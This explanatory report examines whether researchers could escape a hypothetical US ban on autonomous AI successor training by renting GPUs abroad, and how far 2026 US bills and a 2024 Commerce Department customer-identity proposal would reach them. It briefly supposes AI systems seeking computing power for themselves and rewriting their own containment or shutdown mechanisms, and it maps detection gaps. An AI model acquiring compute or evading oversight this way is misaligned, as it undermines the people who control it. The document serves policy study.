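# Renting GPUs abroad to escape a ban on autonomous AI training, and whether customer identity checks would catch it

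## Autonomous training, rented computing power and identity checks

In autonomous successor training, an existing AI system designs and runs the training of a new AI model and judges the result, with little or no human decision in each round. Several US bills of 2026 would forbid or pause it. A national ban binds the people and companies within that nation's reach. The work needs software and a supply of fast chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which a customer can rent over the internet from a data centre in another country. Researchers barred at home might try to carry on with machines in Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or elsewhere. Whether anyone would notice depends largely on how closely the firms that rent out the chips check their customers. Banks call such checks "know your customer", or KYC, and US officials and researchers have proposed extending them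 to cloud computing.

### The training loop

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs score well on some measure. Researchers seldom get a good model from a single run. They work in a training loop, a cycle of four steps that they repeat many times:

1. Propose a change, for instance a different mix of training data or a rewritten piece of the training code.
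2. Train a model with the change in place.
3. Measure the result against the previous best.
4. Decide whether to keep the change, and what to try next.

Programs that search through training settings have long automated parts of this cycle, but they choose among options that a person listed beforehand. A loop becomes autonomous when an AI system also does the proposing and deciding. A person may still have set the goal, and a person or company still pays the bill, but nobody has to approve anything before the next round begins. The boundary is unclear in some cases. A researcher who glances at a summary each morning and lets the loop continue is making a kind of decision, so a legal definition has to specify whether that loop counts as autonomous.

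Small loops of this kind already exist. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic concedes that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparisons between models and with the human are more informative than the figure of 52. People also set the goal and decided how to measure success in advance, and the test produced faster code rather than a more capable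 model.

Anthropic went further in an April 2026 project, which gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The price matters here at least as much as the score, because a start-up or a university group could afford $18,000.

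AI models are still weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a human researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. In June, Anthropic said that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor without people.

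By September, Anthropic had estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks. Some caution is fair, because the estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The figure is also a share of all research work, so it does not mean that Claude trained 26% of a successor alone.

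METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace much of the reasoning behind the conclusions.

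CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the record of a 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research. That would include a programmer accepting a suggested line of code. A ban on autonomous successor training covers much less, and a permitted project and a forbidden one can differ only in who makes the decisions between training runs.

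### How GPU rental works

Few AI developers own the machines they train on, because chips, buildings, power and cooling cost a great deal up front. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes compute providers as intermediaries between chip makers and developers. They usually sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A 2024 US proposal, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, defines IaaS as processing, storage, networking or other basic computing resources on which customers run software of their own choosing. Someone who uploads training code to a rented machine is using IaaS in this sense, but someone who types questions into a finished chatbot is not.

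Up to four parties take part in a rental. The owner buys the chips. The operator houses them, keeps them running and controls who can log in; it may be the same company as the owner or a separate one in another country. A reseller may buy a block of capacity from the operator and sell it on in smaller pieces. The customer logs in over a network, loads code and data, and pays by the hour for each chip. Each seller deals directly only with the next party down the chain, so an operator that sells to a reseller may know the reseller well but know very little about the team using the machines. A 2024 US proposal meant to address this would have allowed US providers to work only with foreign resellers that ran a customer identification program, meaning a written KYC procedure, to the same standard as their own, according to a summary on the legal-news site JD Supra.

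Customers who rent GPUs use the chips remotely and never take possession of them, so laws written for goods that cross a border fit poorly. Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that US export controls limited the sale of advanced chips to China but did not restrict Chinese companies' use of the same chips through the cloud. A US rule of November 2026 addresses that gap. Remote access also has advantages over a sale for a regulator, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time and knows how many hours each customer has used, whereas a chip that has left the country cannot be recalled.

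The customer, the reseller, the operator's head office and the chips can each be in a different country, and a law may apply based on the location of any of them. Heim and colleagues observe that training large AI systems requires chips at one physical site, which makes the work hard to spread thinly over many providers. Small training loops lack that constraint, because each run may fit on a handful of chips.

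### The parts of an identity check

The banking version of KYC is the oldest and most developed, and Egan and Heim used it as the pattern for a scheme covering compute providers. It has five main parts.

The provider first identifies the customer, which gives investigators a name to return to later. For a company, the details Egan and Heim list include its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. The provider then checks these details against government registries. This can expose an invented company or a false address, but a registered company that does no real business will pass. If the customer is a company, the provider also looks for its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The US definition that Egan and Heim cite covers anyone with substantial control over the company or at least 25% of its ownership. This check can show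 that a firm registered in Singapore belongs to someone in another country.

Once the customer has access, the provider monitors its use. It might notice that the customer is using far more computing power than its stated project would need, or that the pattern of use looks like training when the customer had mentioned only running a finished model. Finally, the provider reports suspicious cases to the government. Reports matter most when a customer uses several providers, because an agency that receives reports from all of them can connect accounts that no single provider could. Egan and Heim also propose that providers ask what the computing power is for and look into anyone the customer sublets it to.

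A customer's stated purpose is the hardest answer to check. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data, and training a model and running one can both keep many chips busy. Without reading any code, providers still have the billing records and know the number of chip-hours, the type of machines and how they are connected. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider could probably use such data to recognise large-scale training and could estimate how much computing it consumed. The provider could not verify finer details, such as which training data a customer used, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

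A provider's bill doesn't show whether a person or an AI system made the decisions in a training loop. If a researcher launches forty short training runs in a day, and an AI system working in the researcher's account launches the same forty, the charge is the same. Launches at three in the morning might suggest an AI system, but ordinary scheduling software produces those too. Egan and Heim considered AI systems that seek computing power for themselves, and recommended that providers make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity. That would help against an AI system that opened its own account, but would do little about one working inside the account of a real company with honest paperwork.

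A customer's identity does not reveal what they will use the computing power for. This matters less where the law forbids a class of customers, such as companies on a sanctions list, because a good identity check can establish the violation by itself. But a ban on autonomous successor training forbids an activity, so a team could give its true name, address and owners, pass every identity check, and then break the ban. The records would still be useful afterwards if a whistleblower or a published model gave investigators a reason to look.

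### Units and thresholds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. US export controls express this speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that peaks at 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000.

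A legal trigger can be set on the total FLOP used for a model (a cumulative threshold) or on how much computing power a customer can use at one time (a capacity threshold). Suppose one team rents 1,000 of the chips just described for 100 hours and another rents 100 of them for 1,000 hours. At 40% of peak speed, each team performs about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, so if each trains a single model, a cumulative threshold would cover both teams or neither. A capacity threshold of 500 chips would cover only the team with 1,000.

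Egan and Heim favoured a cumulative threshold because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations. They suggested starting at the level of models like GPT-4, for which they cite an estimated training cost of $50 million. Claude's supervision project cost less than one two-thousandth of that. Egan and Heim also foresaw structuring, which means splitting an activity into parts that each stay under a reporting threshold. A training loop already consists of many separate runs, even when nobody intends to evade a rule.

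### Four test renters

The rules on offshore rental depend on who the customer is, who owns the provider and where the chips are. Four hypothetical customers, A to D, cover the main combinations. In these examples, autonomous successor training is illegal at home for A, B and D, but no such ban applies to C.

- **Renter A** is a US research team that rents from a US cloud company. The chips are in that company's data centre in Malaysia.
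- **Renter B** is the same US team, but it rents from a provider owned in Malaysia or Singapore.
- **Renter C** is a company with its headquarters in China that rents from the same provider as B.
- **Renter D** is a European university group that rents from a US cloud company.

A and B are the central cases because both involve people looking abroad for computing power to do work that is banned at home. In A, a US company still controls access to the chips, and the US government can order it to question customers, keep records or close an account. In B, the team remains within reach of US law, but the company that could observe how it uses the chips answers primarily to another government.

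US chip controls were designed from the start for customers like C, whose nationality alone may determine whether it can rent. D rents from an American provider but is subject to a European ban. The provider could verify D's identity perfectly and still have no duty to enforce the ban D is breaking.

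## The 2026 US bills against self-improving AI, and their reach abroad

As of early December 2026, no country is known to have a ban on autonomous successor training in force, so the bans that renters A, B and D face are still hypothetical. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but it does not forbid them to leave the training to an AI system. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills in Britain and the United States would ban superintelligent AI. Three American bills also deal with AI systems that improve themselves or automate AI research. None is law, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse.

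### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Its main provision would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A small training loop would fall under this ban only if it produced a system far more capable than any such loop has produced so far.

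The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The threshold is cumulative and high for a small team. The 1,000 rented chips in the earlier example would have to train a single model for more than nine months to reach it.

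The provision that comes closest to covering autonomous successor training is a ban on what the bill calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to text quoted by Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. The bill lists six, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of the six, including deploying it only within a company.

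This wording bans a capability rather than the act of autonomously training a successor. A researcher who approved every round of a training loop by hand would still break the rule if the system could have managed without the approvals. That would make prosecution easier, because investigators could test a seized model instead of reconstructing who made which decision between training runs. It also makes the ban very broad. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI, and Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading labs have already developed. That conclusion seems right on the quoted wording, at least for the strongest models. Such a ban would give whole companies, not just a few determined researchers, a reason to look abroad.

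In November, Casar told a podcast that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. Schlangen notes that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released before the full text, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, for companies. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the 20-year penalty would apply only in some cases. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

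According to the sponsors' summary, these penalties apply to any person or entity that attempts to "violate or circumvent" the bans. Renting machines in Malaysia to escape a US ban is circumvention in the ordinary sense of the word. But the summary does not specify whether the prohibition applies to Americans acting abroad, and it has no provision on rented computing power. US policy toward the rest of the world would be to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules.

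### The Khanna and Whitesides bills

Representative Ro Khanna of California announced his Human Control Over AI Act at the end of September 2026, and the first accounts of it rest on a summary he gave to CNBC. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relays that summary and discloses that her outlet had not seen the bill. The headline of Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) indicates that Khanna had not yet introduced it.

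Khanna's bill would forbid recursive self-improvement, as well as models that rewrite their own main goals or their containment or shutdown mechanisms without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Because the bill addresses what a model does, it comes closer to covering autonomous successor training than the Sanders–Casar wording does. Much would still depend on the definitions. In many training loops, one model trains a newer model and stays unchanged itself, so a lawyer could argue that nothing in the loop has improved itself.

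The new agency would license the training and deployment of models, regulate the advanced chips that labs use, and place independent auditors inside every frontier lab. It would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. An auditor inside one of those companies would probably notice a large contract for computing power in Malaysia. The research team in cases A and B would have no auditor because it is not a frontier lab.

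According to Stan, criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Stan does not list training such a system without deploying it. Knowledge is also harder to prove than recklessness, the standard in the Sanders–Casar bill. The only provisions on foreign conduct that Stan mentions are requests that the administration seek binding agreements with other countries and use selective export controls, to discourage China and other rivals from developing dangerous systems.

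The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, sponsored by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would require federal monitoring of autonomous AI research but would not prohibit anything. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from Whitesides' office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, would track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers that have testing agreements with the government for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work completed without human review. Federal tests before a model's release would have to measure autonomous AI research directly. The press release lists no penalties and does not mention conduct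 abroad.

Neither A nor B is likely to have a testing agreement, so this bill probably wouldn't apply to them. It could still matter to a later ban, because a legal definition of "autonomous" would need a measure like the share of work that no human reviewed. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research work suggests that developers can produce rough figures of this kind.

### Place, person and hardware

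A ban can apply based on where someone acts, who they are, or what hardware they use. Which of these it uses affects whether it covers training on chips in another country.

US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court restated in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). If Congress is silent, a court asks where the conduct that the statute is concerned with took place. For renters A and B, both the United States and Malaysia are plausible answers. A prosecutor would stress that the researchers write the code, start the loop and read the results in the United States, while a defence lawyer would stress that the computation runs on chips in Malaysia.

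Whether a US ban reaches training on GPUs rented abroad could depend on which acts the statute prohibits. If it prohibits "training" a model, a team could argue that training happens where the chips are. The Sanders–Casar bill also covers possessing and funding a forbidden system. A team that downloads the finished model to a laptop in Boston possesses it in Boston, and a team that pays the rental bill from an American bank account has arguably funded it from the US. Congress could remove most of the doubt by stating that the ban covers anyone who directs a training run from US soil, wherever the machines are.

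A ban can also cover what people and companies do abroad. One existing model is 15 CFR 744.6, a US export-control regulation that restricts the activities of "US persons" anywhere in the world. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone physically in the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. They need a licence to support certain work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, or to support certain foreign military-intelligence users. "Support" includes shipping goods, even those that aren't American, and performing a contract, service or job that the person knows may assist the work.

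In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, used the regulation to require licences from US persons who supplied or serviced advanced chip factories in China. Within days ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A wilful violation of the export-control statute carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill.

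A ban on autonomous successor training written along these lines would bind the researchers in A and B equally, whether the chips were in Ohio or Johor and no matter who owned them. Renting abroad would not make the training legal, so enforcement would depend on detecting and proving the violation.

ASML's reaction also shows a limit of the comparison. The rule worked quickly there because the government could rely on a large employer, with a legal department and a lot to lose, to make its engineers comply, whereas a five-person start-up has no such intermediary.

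US law can reach abroad by attaching conditions to chips that still apply after export. The United States already does this, most recently in its November 2026 rule on remote access. Another bill from Sanders, written with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would extend this approach. It would halt construction of new AI data centres in the United States and restrict exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar protections, according to Converge Digest's *Sanders AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*.

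The chips' American origin matters little for renter A, because a US company controls the machines and has to obey US orders anyway. It matters more for renter B, whose provider is Malaysian or Singaporean, because it may be the US government's only legal basis for regulating how that provider treats its customers. But chip controls apply to powerful chips, and a small training loop may run well enough on older or slower ones that the controls don't cover.

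Case A would also be easier to prove than case B. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US cloud company must hand over data it controls in response to a valid American order, even if the data is stored abroad. The provider in B would normally receive such a request through its own government, which takes longer and may fail if the conduct is legal there. In both cases, though, much of the evidence would be in the United States, where investigators with a warrant could search the researchers' laptops, code, messages and bank records without the provider's help. To get the warrant, they would first need a reason to suspect the team.

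### Moving abroad and foreign partners

Some researchers might leave the country. A ban based on place would not cover what they did abroad, while a ban based on the person would still cover American citizens, and permanent residents for as long as they kept that status. But if the ban copied its definition of a US person from the export rules, it would stop covering an Indian or French researcher who left California after working there on a temporary visa, because that researcher counts as a US person only while in the United States. American AI laboratories employ many people in this position, so part of their workforce could escape the ban by moving abroad.

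The ban would still apply to US citizens who moved abroad, but it would be hard to enforce against them. Extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries. As long as no other country forbids autonomous successor training, a US request to extradite a researcher from Malaysia would probably fail for that reason. The researcher would still risk arrest on any trip home, which would strongly deter some people but not others.

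Working through a foreign partner raises a different problem, because the ban may not apply to the partner. Suppose a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur rents the chips in its own name and runs an autonomous training loop, while an American colleague writes the code that drives it. If the law banned only running such a loop, the American could claim not to have run one. A support clause like the one in 15 CFR 744.6 would cover the American's work if the American knew what it was for. The Sanders–Casar text covers people who develop or fund a forbidden system, which would probably include someone who writes its core code or pays for it. It is less clear whether the text covers someone who gives advice once a month.

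The export-control definition of a US person includes an American company's foreign branch but not a subsidiary incorporated under another country's law. American citizens who work for such a subsidiary are still US persons, so the subsidiary could lawfully do only work it could staff without them.

### A precedent from reproductive medicine

Opponents of research bans often argue that the work moves somewhere more permissive. In 2016, a team based in the United States completed a procedure abroad that it could not lawfully carry out at home, which makes its situation unusually similar to renter B's.

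The procedure was mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, carry a few genes of their own, which a child inherits from its mother. If those genes are faulty, doctors can move the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria, then fertilise that egg. Since December 2015, a clause in US spending law has prevented the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from accepting applications for trials that involve deliberate, heritable changes to human embryos. The FDA treats mitochondrial replacement as such a change.

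John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, led a team that used the technique for a Jordanian couple whose two earlier children had died of Leigh syndrome, a nervous system disease that faulty mitochondria can cause. The team transferred the embryo to the mother's womb in Mexico, where "there are no rules", Zhang told *New Scientist*. She gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

The FDA wrote to Zhang in August 2017. By its account, the team had created the embryo in the United States and exported it to Mexico. The agency told him that human trials of the technique could not legally proceed in the United States and objected that his company was still marketing it, but the letter imposed no fine.

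So the restriction did push part of the work offshore, and the official response came more than a year after the birth. The rest of the case fits less well with the idea that a ban only moves research. Zhang kept his practice in New York, where the FDA could act against him, and a step carried out in the United States gave the agency grounds to object. The FDA also had little to uncover, because the team had announced the birth and published the details in a medical journal.

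An AI team might be less public about its work than a fertility clinic, which needs publicity to attract patients. A team with a successful training loop could use the resulting model privately or sell access to it without explaining how it was made. The penalties also differ, since a warning letter is a much weaker deterrent than the prospect of 20 years in prison. We also cannot tell from a single case how common offshoring is, because it leaves out doctors who considered going to Mexico but stayed home.

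### The objection about China

A separate objection concerns foreign developers who were never subject to American law. After Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology-policy think tank, argued that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did. In his view, a ban would give China a strategic advantage and do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks.

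Castro's argument about the limits of American jurisdiction is strong. The United States has no legal authority, by territory or nationality, over a Chinese company that trains models in China with Chinese staff. A hardware rule can restrict that company's access to American chips, at home or through a rental like renter C's, but it cannot forbid research on other chips. Castro's claim about risk is weaker, because a ban that fails to eliminate a danger could still delay it, particularly if American laboratories are closest to it. President Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, a pause would stop the most advanced work, and the delay would last roughly as long as China took to catch up. Castro's statement does not consider what governments might do with that time.

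The sponsors' bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligent AI. The sponsors list export controls among the means of preventing it elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home until such an agreement exists. He answered that no other industry is left to make voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument against relying on the companies, but it does not resolve the worry about China, which would apply just as much if every American company behaved perfectly.

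The sponsors' reply therefore depends on agreements that do not yet exist. Sanders urged Trump to work with Chinese President Xi Jinping on limits to AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, and Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Roll Call reported that in the same week Trump told the United Nations General Assembly he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. An agreement with China alone would do little about renter B, whose provider is in Malaysia or Singapore. The United States would need the host country to adopt a similar ban, which would give local authorities grounds to question the provider and make extradition possible.

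## The 2024 US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

The sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar bill lists no provision on rented computing power, but the US Commerce Department had already drafted one. On 29 January 2024, it proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the government when a foreigner used their machines to train a large AI model. No final rule appears to have followed, but a future identity rule would probably start from this draft.

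### From cyberattacks to AI training

The rule began as a cybersecurity measure. Foreign hackers had been renting servers from US companies to steal data and spy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice of the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). They could quickly switch from one server to another, which made them hard to trace, and some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of IaaS.

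The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21 comments. It had not yet proposed a rule when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. The order would also require US providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful in cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers check identities too.

The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) reported the AI order to Congress as a further step under the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015. This explains some puzzling wording in the rule. The statute behind it, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), lets a president who has declared an emergency regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and this emergency concerned foreign cyberattacks.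 A rule with that basis could easily cover foreign customers and cyber risks, but it was poorly suited to regulating American researchers or the automation of research.

The department also kept the proposal out of the export-control regulations (Nixon Peabody, *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service*, 2024), so it did not have to decide whether renting out a chip counts as exporting it.

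### Which companies the rule covered

The proposal defined a US IaaS provider as any "US person" that offered IaaS. "US person" had essentially the same meaning as in the export-control regulation 15 CFR 744.6, so it included an American company's foreign branches. The duties applied to "US IaaS products", meaning those that a US person owned or that ran on US territory. They would therefore have covered IaaS from an American company's own data centre in Malaysia.

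The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud providers from the proposal, after commenters argued in 2021 that the executive order gave the Commerce Department no authority over them. This is a large gap for offshore rental. An American cloud group can run a Malaysian data centre as a branch of the parent or through a company incorporated in Malaysia. The customer may notice no difference, but only the branch would clearly have had to check identities. A subsidiary that held an account with its parent and resold the parent's capacity would arguably have been a foreign reseller, with checks of its own to carry out. The case for exempting a subsidiary was stronger if it owned the machines.

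The proposal covered a wide range of services, including free trials, shares of a machine and whole machines, as long as the customer could run software it chose. The department thought the definition also covered proxy services and domain name resolution, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, a law firm's commentary, objected that customers use these services for predefined tasks, which the definition seemed to exclude, and that the rule would draw in many smaller companies. The objection looks right, but GPU rental falls within the definition on any reading.

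The proposal counted American resellers as providers but let them adopt the customer identification program of the company they bought from. It covered foreign resellers through their supply contracts with US providers, so the US government would not have needed direct authority over a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, for example. The US provider would have had to make sure that each foreign reseller kept a written program, and to give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a failing, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

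It is less clear whether the proposal would have covered resellers further down the chain. The notice describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider. A firm that bought from a foreign reseller and sold to others would have had no such account. The draft regulation's own definition is looser and might have included that firm.

### Checking a customer

The proposed rule required the provider to first work out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rest of the rule did not apply to the account. The provider could not just take the customer's word and had to use "reasonable due diligence", according to the full text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

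For foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider had to obtain:

- the person's full legal name, or every name under which a business had traded;
- a street address and the places from which the customer would use the service;
- for a company, the country whose law it was organised under and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
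- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access.

An IP address identifies an internet connection and often its rough location, so the last item would have helped investigators see where a team worked as well as where it claimed to work. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The list also omits what the customer wanted the computing power for, which Egan and Heim had recommended asking a few months earlier.

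The proposal defined a beneficial owner as someone with a 25% stake or substantial control, the same test Egan and Heim cite, and one foreign beneficial owner was enough to bring an American company's account under the rule. If a Boston start-up had a French co-founder who lived in Paris and held 30% of the shares, the provider would have had to verify her identity. If she moved to Boston, she would have become a US person under the rule, because the definition included anyone located in the country, and the provider would have had nothing further to verify. Influence without a large shareholding was harder to classify, and the department asked the public how to define "substantial control".

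The provider could verify identities with documents, other methods or both. It had to form a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was, and its written program had to set out when it would refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account if it could not form that belief. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* notes that these programs resemble the ones US financial institutions must run. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that identifying and verifying a customer and keeping the records would take an employee 20 minutes on average, which is enough time to check a passport and look up a company in a registry but hardly enough to find out whether the company does any real business.

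The proposal would require providers to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The department chose two years with investigations of cyberattacks in mind, which usually have a victim who complains. An illegal training loop may go unnoticed until someone sells or publishes a model, and by then the provider might have deleted the records.

### Certification, exemptions and penalties

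Each provider would have certified its own program and those of its foreign resellers to the department every year. Under the certification form in AGORA's copy, providers would have had to list their foreign resellers, give the number of foreign accounts they had failed to verify, and describe the tools they used to detect a training run that could produce a reportable model. The department could then have inspected programs and requested audits. Regulators would have learned, probably for the first time, how well each large American provider could recognise training on its own machines.

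A provider could gain an exemption from the identity rules by setting up an approved program to deter abuse. The department would consider whether the program could detect warning signs of cyberattacks, whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and whether it shared analysis with other providers. Some commenters in 2021 had opposed any exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose. The exemption could have made illegal autonomous successor training harder to trace, because a provider with excellent defences against hackers might have stopped collecting identity records. An exempt provider would still have had to report large training runs.

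The Commerce Secretary could also order "special measures" forbidding US providers to open or keep accounts for foreign persons in a country where significant numbers of people used US cloud services for cyberattacks or resold them for that purpose. A similar order could name a single foreign person. Each measure would expire after 365 days unless the secretary extended it. The draft regulation gave providers at least 180 days to comply, though the notice introducing it refers to 30 days after publication. Hosting AI training that was banned in the US would not have been grounds for a measure, so the secretary could not have used this power to put pressure on Malaysia for hosting it.

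A provider that broke the rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could have brought a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. These penalties were for breaches of the identity and reporting rules, so a customer who identified themselves truthfully and then trained a forbidden model would not have incurred them.

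### Reports on large training runs

The proposal required providers to check identities for every foreign account. They had to report AI training only when they had "knowledge" of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that led or might lead to the training of a large AI model whose capabilities "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Knowledge included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, and a provider could not avoid it by deliberately ignoring the evidence.

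This definition covered only models that could aid or automate some part of a cyberattack. Its examples include finding software vulnerabilities, disinformation, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). Almost any good general-purpose language model can help write a convincing fraudulent email, so this condition would have excluded few of them. The law firms Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini both read the definition as potentially covering every sufficiently large model.

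Size was therefore the deciding condition, but the proposal set no number for it. A model qualified if it met the technical conditions for a "dual-use foundation model", which implied at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), or had other "technical parameters of concern". The department would publish the exact conditions later and could revise them as the technology changed.

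Biden's order had set a provisional test, which required both more than 10²⁶ operations and a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. The team from the earlier example, with 1,000 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster would need 100,000 of those chips to reach a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second.

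The provider had 15 days to report after the transaction or after learning of it. A foreign reseller had the same time to report to its US supplier, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report had to include the identity of the customer and its ultimate owner, and estimates of the number of operations and the start and end dates of the run. It also had to cover training practices, including the main type of chip, and the security around the finished model. It did not have to cover whether a person or an AI system had decided to launch the run, though the department could have asked in a follow-up request.

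The draft's worked examples handle some awkward cases sensibly. If an American company trains a model for a foreign one on machines in a third company's building, the company doing the training must report the transaction, but the building's owner need not. A transaction can also become reportable after training has begun if the model turns out to be more capable than planned.

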